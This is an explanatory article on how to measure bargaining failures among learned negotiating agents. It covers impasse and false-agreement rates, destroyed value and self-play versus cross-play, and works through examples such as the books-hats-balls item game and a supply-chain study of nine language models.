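# Measuring the cost of conflict in learned bargaining: disagreement, destroyed value and exploitability

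## What counts as a bargaining failure, and what must be fixed before measuring it

Bargaining is how parties who could gain from an agreement decide which one to make. Firms have begun to delegate it to software. Walmart uses negotiating agents from Pactum for small purchasing contracts with thousands of suppliers, as Liang and Xu (2026) report in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. Some software negotiators are reinforcement learners, which improve by trial and error against a numerical reward. Others are large language models that follow written instructions, called a prompt. Both are learned agents, meaning that their behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules.

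Learned agents can fail to agree, agree late, or accept terms that leave both sides worse off than necessary. Measuring the loss means comparing what happened with what could have happened, and what could have happened depends on choices the evaluator makes before bargaining begins.

### The bargaining problem

The modern definition of a bargaining problem comes from the mathematician John Nash. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) describes two people who can "collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way". Agreement then takes more than finding a way to cooperate, because each person may prefer a different one and hold out for it. A bargaining problem therefore exists when several possible deals would leave every party better off than no deal, and the parties rank those deals differently.

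*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) defines a bargaining problem in a way that suits learned agents, as a game with several efficient equilibria over which the players' preferences conflict. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by departing alone. An outcome is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no other outcome improves one player's payoff without lowering another's. In such a game, two players who both want to cooperate can still end up with nothing, because each is cooperating on different terms. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, but the players agree on what cooperating would mean.

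Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, formally describes the bargaining problem as the set of payoff pairs that some agreement could produce, together with the pair of disagreement payoffs that the players get without an agreement. Economists also call a disagreement payoff an outside option, and negotiation teachers call it a BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".

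If deal x pays party i the amount uᵢ(x) and disagreement pays dᵢ, the party's gain from the deal is uᵢ(x) − dᵢ. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests language models on business-school negotiation exercises, uses this definition. The surplus of a deal is the sum of all parties' gains, and the available surplus is the largest surplus that any possible deal reaches. If no deal gives every party a positive gain, walking away is the right result and there is no failure to measure.

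### One book, two hats and three balls

A small game makes the definitions concrete. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) devised it for *Deal or No Deal?*, an early attempt to train neural networks to negotiate in English, and researchers still use it to train language models. Two players divide a pool of books, hats and balls. Each has private values for the items, scaled so that the whole pool is worth 10 points to either player. No agreement pays both players zero. Here is one such pool:

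| | Book (one) | Hats (two) | Balls (three) | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 4 | 3 each | 0 each | 10 |
| Value to B | 1 | 0 each | 3 each | 10 |

There are 24 ways to divide these items, and 17 of them leave both players above zero. Only two of the 24 are efficient. Balls are worth nothing to A and hats are worth nothing to B, so an efficient deal gives A both hats and B all three balls. The two efficient deals differ only in who gets the book. If A gets it, the payoffs are (10, 9), with A's listed first. If B gets it, they are (6, 10). Each player prefers the deal that gives it the book, although the book is worth four points to A and only one to B.

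Now suppose the players settle on a split that looks even, with three items each. A takes the book, one hat and one ball, and B takes one hat and two balls. The payoffs are (7, 6). Each player gets three points less than at (10, 9) because each holds something that only the other wanted. Neither can see this from its own values, so only an evaluator who knows both sets of values can call the split a failure.

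### What to fix and log

An evaluator should settle six things before the first negotiation and log them with every episode: the disagreement payoffs, the set of possible deals, the cost of delay, who knows what, the protocol, and who the partners are.

Disagreement payoffs must be fixed first because every gain is measured from them. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can barter nine objects but have no money. Before trading, Bill's goods are worth 12 to him and Jack's are worth 6 to Jack. After the trade predicted by Nash's theory, Bill's holdings are worth 24 to him and Jack's are worth 11 to Jack. The trade adds 17 points, but someone who recorded only the final holdings would put the gain at 35.

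Nash also considered only cases in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without consent. Two traders who fail to agree keep what they brought, but for two states, or two automated systems able to damage each other, the disagreement payoff can lie far below the status quo. (Roth calls the no-agreement point the "status quo", which suits the traders but not the states.) Suppose a failed division of the items sets off a quarrel in which each player loses five points, so the disagreement payoff is (−5, −5). The surplus available at (10, 9) rises from 19 to 29, and the even-looking split now captures 23 of 29 points (79%) instead of 13 of 19 (68%). The agents' score rises by eleven percentage points although their behavior hasn't changed.

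The set of possible deals must also be specified carefully. If the players may toss a coin to choose between the two efficient divisions, they can get (8, 9.5) on average, which no division of the items gives them. Nash assumed that such lotteries were available, and he noted that money widens the set further. If A and B can pay each other in points, (6, 10) is no longer efficient, because A could keep the book and pay B two points, leaving both better off at (8, 11). The same outcome can therefore be a success under one set of rules and a shortfall under another. The log should also record any terms that a party may not accept, to which Zhu and colleagues assign a payoff of minus infinity.

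Delay destroys value only if the rules of the game make later deals worth less. Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, ran the item game in two versions. In one, the players have ten rounds and lose nothing by waiting until the last. In the other, a deal loses 6.5% of its value with each round, and every round has a 12.5% chance of ending the game with nothing for anyone. Each further round then leaves 0.935 × 0.875, or about 82%, of a deal's expected value. Suppose A and B could agree on (7, 6) now. If they find (10, 9) one round later instead, its expected value is 8.2 for A and 7.4 for B, so both gain by continuing to search. If finding it takes two rounds, the expected values fall to 6.7 and 6.0, and A would have done better with (7, 6).

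For a language model, the cost of delay may exist only as a sentence in the prompt. Liang and Xu separate the patience prescribed in the prompt from the real cost of waiting to the principal, the person or firm the agent bargains for. Agents exchange offers in seconds, but how long a firm actually waits depends on human review and approval. An evaluator who records only the figure in the prompt can report a large loss from a delay that did the firm no harm, or miss a loss that the firm did incur.

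The log must also record what each side knew, because private information makes some loss unavoidable even for ideal bargainers, and it would be unfair to count that loss against the agent. In Liang and Xu's experiments, for example, the buyer knows whether demand for its product is high or low, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. Both know the production cost and each other's patience. It also helps to check that an agent keeps to its own private values throughout the conversation. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), a method for training language models over many turns of dialogue, puts a reminder of those values before each of the agent's turns in the item game, since untuned models otherwise drift away from them.

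The protocol covers who speaks first, how many rounds there are, and what closes a deal. Versions of the item game differ in what closes a deal. Lewis and colleagues had each player separately record the agreement, and gave both a score of zero if the records conflicted. *Iterative Policy Optimization* closes a deal only when one player makes a proposal and the other accepts it, both in a set format; "I agree" in plain text has no effect. Liang and Xu used a second language model to extract the final terms from the conversation, then checked 300 cases with a model from a different company. The two models agreed in every case on whether there was a deal. A wider scan still found four contracts in which an agent had entered the price per unit instead of the total. Four is a trivial number among 9,840 negotiations, but such an error can make a sound contract look disastrous, so it is worth keeping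 the raw transcripts.

### Who the partners are

A negotiator can only be scored with a particular partner. Self-play tests an agent with the partner it trained with, while cross-play tests it with a partner trained separately. Hu, Lerer and colleagues made the contrast prominent in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), where they paired agents from separate training runs as an easy substitute for testing with unfamiliar partners. Agents trained with one existing method, SAD, coordinated well with themselves but failed with every other SAD agent.

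The usual summary is a gap between two averages. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) set it out in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* Let run 1 produce agents A₁ and B₁ for the two roles, let run 2 produce A₂ and B₂, and let J be the reward a pair earns. Then:

- self-play score = ½ [J(A₁, B₁) + J(A₂, B₂)]
- cross-play score = ½ [J(A₁, B₂) + J(A₂, B₁)]

The gap is the first minus the second. The formula assumes that both players share one reward. In bargaining, each player has a separate payoff, so the evaluator has to keep both and state how J combines them. Using total points is enough for an illustration.

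Suppose the agents in run 1 have settled on giving the book to A, and those in run 2 on giving it to B. In self-play the pairs earn 19 and 16 points, an average of 17.5. When A₁ plays B₂, both insist on the book and they reach no deal. When A₂ plays B₁, neither insists on it, and the result depends on the rule for closing a deal. Under a rule of proposal and acceptance, A₂ asks for only the hats, B₁ accepts, and the pair earns 16. The average cross-play score is then 8, and the gap is 9.5. If each player instead writes down the division it is used to, as Lewis and colleagues' rule allows, the records conflict and this pair also earns nothing. The same four agents then have a gap of 17.5.

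This is close to what happens in practice. Li and Wellman note that separate runs of the same training method can adopt different conventions for making offers. Stastny and colleagues trained agents with LOLA, an algorithm in which each learner accounts for how its partner learns. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents from separate runs still cooperated with each other. Another repeated game had two efficient outcomes, worth (4, 1) and (2, 2), and players got nothing if their choices didn't match. Separate runs settled on different outcomes in that game, and their agents did badly together. Agents trained to follow conflicting fairness rules did even worse.

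Deployed negotiators will mostly be in cross-play, because a buyer and a seller choose their vendors separately and neither has much reason to let the other's agent practise against its own. In early work, Lewis and colleagues trained their hardest-bargaining model against a fixed imitation of human players. It reached agreement in 94.4% of dialogues with that imitation but only 57.2% with real people, who often chose to score zero points rather than give in to a partner that kept repeating its demand.

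The distinction is a little less clear for language models, because two copies of one model have usually never trained together. Zhu and colleagues call such pairings mirror-play. The copies still share habits, so mirror-play can hide how a model behaves with different partners. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that large models that always cooperated with their own copies and with each other in the prisoner's dilemma ended up in mutual defection whenever the partner was one particular small model.

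An evaluator must decide how different the partners have to be. Training one program several times with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance events in a run) costs much less than commissioning independent teams. Wolski and colleagues tested this approach on eleven variants of one program, with eight seeds each, in a cooperative game called Yokai. Cross-play averaged 4.89 points within a variant and 4.85 between variants, so different seeds were a fair proxy for different variants. But players in Yokai share the same goal and have no stake in which convention they adopt. For bargaining, different seeds seem to be the minimum an evaluator should try, and agents from different developers are a better test.

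### Four ways to lose value, and a separate harm

With these things fixed, the ways to lose value are easy to tell apart. The most obvious is failing to reach a deal, which in the item game means the players lose all 19 available points.

A deal loses value when it is delayed. Liang and Xu found that nine language models reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations, but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. At the discount rates given in the prompts, the delay alone consumed 21% to 34% of the surplus that fully informed bargainers could have reached. They present this as a stress test, and a real firm's loss could be much smaller.

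A deal is poor, like (7, 6), if another deal would have been better for both sides. Poor deals are easy to miss because the log shows an agreement and two satisfied parties. *From Chats to Markets* (2026), which tests language models as buyers and sellers, found that no more than 8.2% of any model's negotiations timed out, yet the best model scored only 42.3 overall, well below the benchmark's ceiling. People also make poor deals. In one of Zhu and colleagues' job-offer exercises, 23 pairs of trained business students captured an average of 87% of the achievable surplus, compared with 96% for two copies of GPT-5 and 75% for two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

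Costly fighting destroys what the parties already had. In the version of the item game where failure starts a quarrel, the players forgo 19 points of gains and lose another 10 points between them. Fighting can also come before a deal, as when a strike ends in a settlement, so the log should record its cost separately from the final terms.

A deal that leaves one side worse off than disagreement is a different kind of harm, because it may not destroy any value. Suppose A has a standing offer elsewhere worth 8 points but accepts (6, 10) anyway. The deal still yields a surplus of 8 over disagreement, so a measure of total value would record a gain, even though A is two points worse off than without a deal. Liang and Xu told their agents to reject any contract that lost them money. In their weakest group of models, which included GPT-4o mini, 19.2% of negotiations still ended in a contract that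 lost money for one party, compared with 0.6% in the middle group and none in the strongest.

Scoring rules can hide such contracts. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), another negotiation benchmark, scores a missed deal as zero, but keeps the negative score of a loss-making deal and flags it separately as a critical violation. If an agent gains half the surplus in one negotiation and loses as much in the next, its average under this rule is zero. Rounding the loss up to zero would raise the average to 25% of the surplus and give the bad contract the same score as a missed deal.

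## Counting failed negotiations

The easiest thing to count in a log of negotiations is how many ended without a deal. Each of those is an impasse, but an impasse is a failure only if some deal would have left every party better off. The impasse rate therefore covers feasible negotiations, the ones where such a deal exists, and ignores the rest:

- impasse rate = feasible negotiations that end without a deal ÷ all feasible negotiations

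The companion error is agreeing when no deal can benefit everyone. It has its own denominator:

- false-agreement rate = infeasible negotiations that end in a deal ÷ all infeasible negotiations

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced TERMS-Bench, scores feasible and infeasible negotiations separately in this way. Its agents bargain over a single price, so a negotiation is feasible if the most the buyer will pay exceeds the least the seller will accept. Negotiations over several issues need the general test, which is whether some contract gives every party a positive gain. Zhu and colleagues don't count a gain of exactly zero, because a party with nothing to gain may prefer to walk away and avoid the effort and risk.

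### Two agents with the same deal rate

Suppose agents P and Q each go through the same 100 negotiations, of which 70 are feasible and 30 are not.

| | P: deal | P: no deal | Q: deal | Q: no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible (70) | 70 | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| Infeasible (30) | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Both agents have a deal rate of 70%. P makes no mistakes. Q misses 30 of the 70 deals worth making (an impasse rate of 43%) and signs all 30 that it should have refused (a false-agreement rate of 100%). An agent would have a record like Q's if it held out against partners who could concede more and gave in to those who couldn't.

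If f is the share of negotiations that are feasible, m the impasse rate and a the false-agreement rate, then

deal rate = f(1 − m) + (1 − f)a

For Q this is 0.7 × 4/7 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.7. A flawless agent has m = a = 0, so its deal rate is f. Deal rates from test sets with different shares of feasible episodes therefore can't be compared. Zhang and colleagues gave each agent 1,800 episodes, two thirds of them feasible, so a flawless agent would have reached a deal in only 67% of episodes.

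Neither error rate means much without the other, since an agent that never agrees to a deal has a false-agreement rate of zero. On TERMS-Bench, GPT-4o-mini closed none of the infeasible episodes, but it also closed only 52.2% of the feasible ones, while the other twelve models closed nearly all of those.

Zhu and colleagues checked for both errors when they chose models for PieArena. In an exercise called Site Purchase, the buyer insists on full freedom to use a site and the seller will sell only if its current use continues. Their price limits overlap, so a careless agent might haggle, but no price can settle the dispute over use. Of 232 models, 149 walked away in all six runs. Only 20 of those 149 then passed a job-offer exercise in which a good deal existed. To pass, a model had to reach a deal in all six runs, with matching terms that broke no hard limit and left both sides better off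 than disagreement. Because a model could fail on any of these conditions, the drop from 149 to 20 doesn't show how many models failed to reach a deal. With only six runs, a model that wrongly accepts a deal one time in ten would also still pass the Site Purchase test 53% of the time.

The two-by-two table counts every deal in a feasible negotiation as a success, even a loss-making contract like those in Liang and Xu's experiments. An evaluator should mark loss-making deals separately.

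### How a negotiation can end without a deal

A negotiation can fail because a party walks away, the time or turns run out, a party makes a move that the rules don't allow, a model refuses to take part, or both sides announce a deal while having different terms in mind. If the negotiation was feasible, all of these failures leave the available gains unrealized and belong in the impasse rate, but their causes differ so much that each needs a separate code in the log.

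Far more negotiations can fail because time runs out than because one side walks away. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest negotiated a job offer. With a limit on the number of turns, they reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations, and in all five failures one side chose its outside option. With a limit of four to six minutes, announced only at the start, they reached a deal in only 4%. Telling them at every turn how much time was left raised this to 32%. The offers were about equally good in both timed versions, but the agents accepted them far more often when told the time left. An evaluator who saw only the 96% impasse rate might conclude that the model could not bargain.

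Other timeouts occur because the agents don't stop negotiating. This caused most of the deadlocks in the transcripts from *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which tests language models as buyers and sellers of consumer goods. Buyers often kept pushing for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum.

In an infeasible negotiation, where no deal is possible, a timeout gives the right result but doesn't show that the agent recognized the infeasibility. Zhang and colleagues therefore also record how often the agent recognized it and ended the talks itself.

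The impasse rate depends on whether the evaluator counts episodes that end in an invalid move. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a buyer whose episode ended with a reward of −1 if it broke the required format or offered more than its budget. Walking away or running out of turns earned zero. Suppose such a buyer goes through 100 feasible negotiations and ends with 81 deals, 9 walk-aways and 10 invalid moves. Its impasse rate is 19% if the invalid episodes count and 10% (9 of 90) if the evaluator discards them. A firm deciding whether to deploy the buyer needs the 19% figure, while the 10% figure is closer to a measure of bargaining skill.

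The number of failed negotiations also depends on how strictly the software parses the final message. In PieArena, only 68.3% of Claude Opus 4.5's final outputs followed the required format without repair. The others often failed because the model had added an explanation to otherwise correct terms. Zhu and colleagues repaired such outputs and recorded the formatting fault separately, and the model's deal rate stayed above 84%. A stricter program would have counted many of those deals as impasses.

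Bad formatting and impasse can also occur together without one causing the other. *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (2026) reports on agents that negotiated in a compressed message format. When at least one party followed the format less than half the time, 53 of 72 dialogues (74%) ended in impasse, compared with 93 of 212 (44%) when both followed it at least 90% of the time. Garbled messages may have blocked some deals, but one of the three pairs of models produced none of the well-formatted dialogues, so differences between the models could also explain the gap.

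Counts of failed negotiations can easily omit refusals. Before comparing models, Zhu and colleagues dropped those that refused to negotiate or failed to stay in their assigned roles. That makes sense for ranking bargaining skill, but a firm that deployed one of the dropped models would have faced those impasses. A report should therefore state how many models or episodes it excluded and why.

### When both sides say "agreed"

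Both parties can end a negotiation satisfied without having agreed to the same terms. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (2024), two agents close a deal when each writes a set phrase. They can write it while their offers are still far apart, or agree completely and forget to write it. The paper therefore defines a "soft" agreement, in which both agents' private notes list the same acceptable offers, and a "hard" agreement, in which both agents also write the phrase.

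PieArena relies on written terms instead of private notes. After the talks, each party separately submits the final contract, issue by issue. If ω₁ₖ and ω₂ₖ are the terms that the two parties submit for issue k, then

verified agreement = 1 if ω₁ₖ = ω₂ₖ for every issue k and the contract breaks no hard constraint; otherwise 0

The deal rate is the share of negotiations that end in a deal. It ranged from 78.9% to 96.5% across the 13 models that played against each other in three exercises. Impasse rates therefore ranged from 3.5% to 21.1%, even though a mutually beneficial deal was possible in all three exercises.

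Conflicting contracts count as no deal, as they do under Lewis and colleagues' rule for the item game. When Zhu and colleagues had people negotiate with a model, they tried to catch such conflicts before they became final. One side proposed to close by sending a fixed marker with the full terms. The other side either returned the same marker and terms or sent a different marker to report a misunderstanding, which ended the session without a deal.

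Verification confirms only that the parties have the same contract in mind. PieArena separately checks whether each party did at least as well as its outside option, and ERNIE-4.5 passed that check only 95.0% of the time.

Verified agreement also can't be used to count false agreements. In Site Purchase, every possible contract breaks one side's hard constraint, so a pair that signs one has no verified agreement, just like a pair that correctly walked away. To count false agreements, an evaluator needs the deals the parties declared, before any check on the terms.

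### What a veto can protect

Even in a feasible negotiation, a party may do better with an impasse than with the offer it turned down. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had one language model play the representatives of three groups, and told each of them to maximize its group's payoff. One of the three acted as proposer and chose a single plan, on which all three then voted. If the plan failed, every group received the game's disagreement payoff.

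In the first study, GPT-4.1 played 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted. Each game offered eight plans, and exactly one would leave all three groups better off than the fallback, so every game was feasible. Ali ran each game in two versions under each voting rule, for 24 votes per rule. Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and in each case at least one group lost points. Under unanimity, two offers passed, and both benefited all three groups.

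Majority rule had a much lower impasse rate than unanimity (37.5% against 91.7%), but it never produced a deal that all three groups had reason to sign. When Ali also included six games in which the groups' interests were aligned, unanimity raised the worst-off group's payoff by an average of 5.11 points on a 100-point scale.

The proposer offered the one plan that helped everyone in only two of the 24 votes under unanimity, and it passed both times. The many impasses came from votes on other plans, so they don't show that the voters were too quick to say no.

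A later experiment with another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, recorded what the voters had wanted. Each game now had four plans. Before the proposer chose one, the representative whose group stood to lose under the proposer's favorite plan could publicly request a plan. One game had these payoffs:

| Plan | Proposer | Requesting party | Third party | Groups that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
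| Offered | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| Never mentioned | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |

The requesting party had asked for a plan that helped everyone, and the proposer could have offered either of two such plans. The proposer instead offered the plan with the highest total, 181 points against 125 for the fallback, which would have lowered the requesting party's score from 42 to 33. The requesting party voted no and kept its 42 points. An evaluator who looked only at totals would count the veto as a loss of 56 points, and the ballot record would show that the requesting party blocked the deal.

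Ali played 60 games of this kind, each with two copies of the proposer. Both copies received the payoffs, the request and a reminder that the offer needed three yes votes. One copy also received a count of the groups that would gain under each plan. The count raised the number of mutually beneficial agreements from 6 to 31 of 60, an increase of 41.7 percentage points (95% interval 18.8 to 58.5). The voters, who never received the counts, approved all 37 offers that helped everyone. Each of the other 83 offers would have reduced the requesting party's points, and that party vetoed all of them.

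The improvement is large, but 31 of 60 is about what a proposer would achieve by picking at random, since two of the four plans helped everyone. Without the counts, the model did much worse than chance, mostly because it kept offering plans that helped its own group and hurt another. Putting the requested plan to a vote would have offered a mutual gain in all 60 games. It's unclear whether the counts led the proposer to think about how the others would vote or just to pick a plan marked "3".

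These voters knew exactly what each offer was worth to them. Ali did not test voters with private information, whose vetoes could be bluffs or mistakes. Still, an evaluator can't tell from a list of votes which compromise was never offered. To find out why talks failed, the evaluator needs to log the requests and the available plans along with the votes.

### When holding out pays

A negotiator may also accept some impasses in exchange for better terms. MiCRO, a hand-written strategy that involves no learning, does this. It ranks all possible deals from best to worst for itself and offers the best one first. It moves one step down the list only if its opponent has made at least as many different offers as it has. Otherwise it repeats an old offer.

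Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025), in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, extended the strategy to three or more parties by having each agent wait for whichever opponent has conceded least. In their first version, negotiations could get stuck because two agents would wait for the third to make a new offer, while the third kept accepting an old offer from one of them that the other kept rejecting. All three were willing to concede further, but none did. Counting an acceptance as a concession fixed the problem, so the impasse came from the rule for counting concessions rather than from incompatible interests.

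They then tested the corrected version in three-party negotiations against the winners of three international competitions for negotiating programs. Scores are out of 100:

| Agent | Ended without a deal | Average score when there was a deal | Average score overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 7.4% | 87.5 | 81.4 |
| AgreeableAgent | 1.7% | 81.7 | 80.5 |
| PonPoko | 10.4% | 88.1 | 79.6 |
| Atlas3 | 1.0% | 76.5 | 75.8 |

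Atlas3 almost always reached a deal and earned the least. MiCRO failed more than seven times as often but earned 5.6 points more on average, because its deals were 11 points better. PonPoko failed even more often, and its slightly better deals did not make up for the extra failures. MiCRO's lead over Atlas3 is many times the standard error, but Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues caution that its lead over AgreeableAgent may not be statistically significant.

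Whether a tough strategy scores well also depends on the partners. PonPoko had the best average of the four with two AgreeableAgents (91.8) and the worst with two MiCRO agents (61.5). An agent's own average does not measure the results of the other two parties, who also lose when the talks fail.

### What the impasse rate is good for

The impasse rate is easy to compute. Once the evaluator knows which negotiations were feasible, it requires only a record of whether each one ended in a deal, and payoffs don't have to be on a common scale. This makes it a good early warning. During the training run described by Liu and colleagues, the buyer for a time opened with offers so low that many negotiations deadlocked. Its average reward merely flattened for a while, because a few very favorable deals offset the zeros from failed negotiations. The impasse rate shows this kind of problem directly.

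Counting failed negotiations can also help identify the conditions in which bargaining fails. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), 330 of 1,080 trials ended without agreement, and pairs with aggressive objectives generally agreed less often than pairs with fairness-oriented ones. Developers can use such differences to decide which transcripts to read first.

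The impasse rate is a poor target because an agent can reduce it to zero by accepting any deal that beats its outside option. It also weights all failures equally, although many failed deals may have had little value to lose. A low rate does not mean that the deals were good, either. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), language-model agents reached agreement in 96.2% of 160 negotiations, with no protocol failures, but the average deal still lost 20.5% of the available joint value.

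## Measuring destroyed value

Destroyed value measures how much the parties lost, whether they failed to agree or signed a poor deal. If V is the largest total surplus they could have reached and S is the total they received, then

destroyed value = V − S

In the item game, V is 19. The even-looking split worth (7, 6) destroys 19 − 13 = 6 points, and an impasse destroys all 19.

Dividing destroyed value by V makes negotiations of different sizes comparable. The (7, 6) split destroys 6/19 of the available surplus, or 32%, so its efficiency is 68%. Zhu and colleagues report efficiency this way. When they added steps in which a model tracked its partner's preferences and planned each round, the average loss in their job-offer exercise fell from 25% to 14% for two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 4% to 3% for two copies of GPT-5.

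The evaluator has to decide which deals count when finding V, because a party may be right to refuse the deal with the highest total. In Ali's game with four plans, the vetoed plan was worth 56 points more than the fallback, and the best plan that helped all three groups was worth 44 more. So the veto destroyed 56 points if V covers every plan, and 44 if it covers only plans that everyone had reason to accept. The narrower definition is fairer to the negotiators, but it allows efficiency to exceed 100% when a party accepts a deal it had reason to refuse. If the vetoed plan had passed, for example, its efficiency would have been 56/44, or 127%.

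### When payoffs can be added

Measuring destroyed value means adding up the parties' payoffs, which makes sense only if the payoffs share a unit, such as money. If the parties can also pay each other, a deal with a higher total can leave both better off than one with a lower total, because the side that gains can compensate the side that loses. Even then, the total counts a dollar the same whether it goes to Walmart or to a small supplier.

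Points in a game are a less reliable measure of destroyed value, because their scale is arbitrary. Suppose one point in the item game is worth $1 to A and $5 to B. Giving the book to A then produces $10 + $45 = $55, and giving it to B produces $6 + $50 = $56. The players destroy three points by giving the book to B, but they destroy one dollar by giving it to A.

The (7, 6) split is a loss on either scale (32% in points and 34% in dollars) because both players would have preferred another deal. Rescaling matters most when the players disagree about which deal is better.

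### Large and small negotiations

Suppose two agents, F and G, each handle 100 negotiations. In each set, 99 are worth $10 apiece and one is worth $1,000, for a total of $1,990. F fails in ten of the small negotiations, and G fails only in the large one.

| | Agent F | Agent G |
|---|---|---|
| Impasse rate | 10% | 1% |
| Destroyed value | $100 | $1,000 |
| Mean of the per-negotiation losses | 10% | 1% |
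| Total loss ÷ total at stake | 5% | 50% |

The last two rows come from the same data:

- mean of ratios = average of (Vᵢ − Sᵢ) ÷ Vᵢ over all negotiations i
- ratio of totals = sum of (Vᵢ − Sᵢ) ÷ sum of Vᵢ

The mean of ratios gives every negotiation equal weight. When each negotiation either succeeds completely or fails completely, as here, it equals the impasse rate. The ratio of totals weights each negotiation by the value at stake, so it is the right figure for a firm that wants to know how much money its agent lost. It is a noisier measure of skill, because half of an agent's score here depends on a single negotiation. If the test set contains no large negotiation, neither average will show G's weakness. Tail measures are needed to look for such failures.

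Negotiations with little at stake can also distort the mean of ratios. Suppose two parties could gain only $1 in total but sign a contract that loses them $20 in total. They have destroyed $21, or 2,100% of the available surplus, and this one contract adds 21 percentage points to the average loss over 100 negotiations. If no deal could benefit anyone, V is zero and the ratio is undefined. The dollar figure still works, since a false agreement that loses the parties $20 has destroyed $20.

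### Nine models in a supply chain

Liang and Xu measured destroyed value in a game with money at stake. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. They bargain over a quantity and a total payment. Demand averages either 80 units or 40, and only the buyer knows which. The two sides take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both earn nothing if they fail to agree.

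The payment only moves money from one side to the other, so the joint surplus depends on the quantity alone:

joint surplus = $60 × expected sales − $30 × quantity

At these prices the best quantity equals average demand, which makes V about $2,161 when demand is high and $961 when it is low. A pair that compromises on 60 units destroys 17% of the surplus when demand is high, because the buyer runs out of stock, and 38% when demand is low, because much of the stock goes unsold. A seller who doesn't know the demand can easily make this mistake, and sellers who made the first offer proposed 60.5 units on average.

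In the main experiment, each of nine models negotiated with a copy of itself. The models were a flagship, a mid-tier model and an older baseline from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Each model did so 15 times under each of 16 conditions, which varied the demand, the first mover and the stated cost of delay. The rates below come from these 2,160 negotiations. The other 7,680 of the study's 9,840 negotiations paired different models or changed one feature of the setup. Losses are percentages of the available surplus, before any cost of delay, and may not add up because of rounding.

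| Models | Reached a deal | Lost to impasse | Lost in loss-making contracts | Lost to other poor terms | Total loss | Deals that lost one side money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 3.2 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 9.0 | 19.2% |
| All nine | 98.9% | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 6.5% |

The agents captured 95.4% of the available surplus. Impasses account for only a quarter of the loss, and most of it came from profitable deals for the wrong quantity. Buyers with high demand ordered at least 5% too little in 39% of their deals. A small order can help such a buyer pass for one with low demand and pay less, though Liang and Xu caution that the quantities alone don't prove this motive. Private information alone explains little of the loss from wrong quantities, because ideal bargainers in their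 theoretical benchmark lose almost no surplus this way.

These losses are means of ratios, so the 24 impasses count equally, although 19 of them happened when demand was low and less was at stake. Dividing total surplus lost by total surplus available gives a loss from impasses of 0.9% instead of 1.1%. The overall loss hardly changes (4.7% instead of 4.6%), because quantities were further from the efficient level when demand was high, which offsets the smaller loss from impasses.

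The two averages are close because the stakes vary only by a factor of about two. They could differ more for an agent that fails to reach a deal more often when more is at stake. Liang and Xu repeated the experiment for the three OpenAI models with a resale price of $120, which more than triples the surplus. GPT-4o-mini's impasse rate rose from 9.2% to 15.4%, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 still reached a deal every time. A firm that tested GPT-4o-mini only on small contracts would underestimate its losses on large ones.

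### Bad contracts that destroy nothing

In one of Liang and Xu's examples of a loss-making contract, a buyer with low demand offered $2,400 for 40 units that it could expect to resell for only $2,161. The buyer loses $239 and the seller earns $1,200. The quantity is ideal, so the pair captures the entire $961 surplus and the destroyed value is zero.

This explains why 6.5% of deals lost money for one side but added only 0.6 percentage points to the total loss. On average, these deals destroyed about 9% of the surplus available to the pair. Most of the harm was a transfer from one party to the other.

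These contracts came mainly from two of the three baseline models, GPT-4o-mini (36.2% of its deals) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%). Those two are the only models of the nine that don't reason at length before answering. The third baseline model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasons at length, and only 2.9% of its deals lost money for one side. But GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B are also among the oldest models, so the comparison can't show that reasoning made the difference.

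### What drives the total and what drives the split

Liang and Xu also estimated how much of the variation in total surplus, and in the buyer's share of it, was explained by four factors: the model's capability tier, the level of demand, who made the first offer, and the patience that the prompt assigned to each side. Tier accounted for 66% of the explained variation in total surplus, and patience for 7%. For the buyer's share, patience accounted for 90% of the explained variation and tier for 8%.

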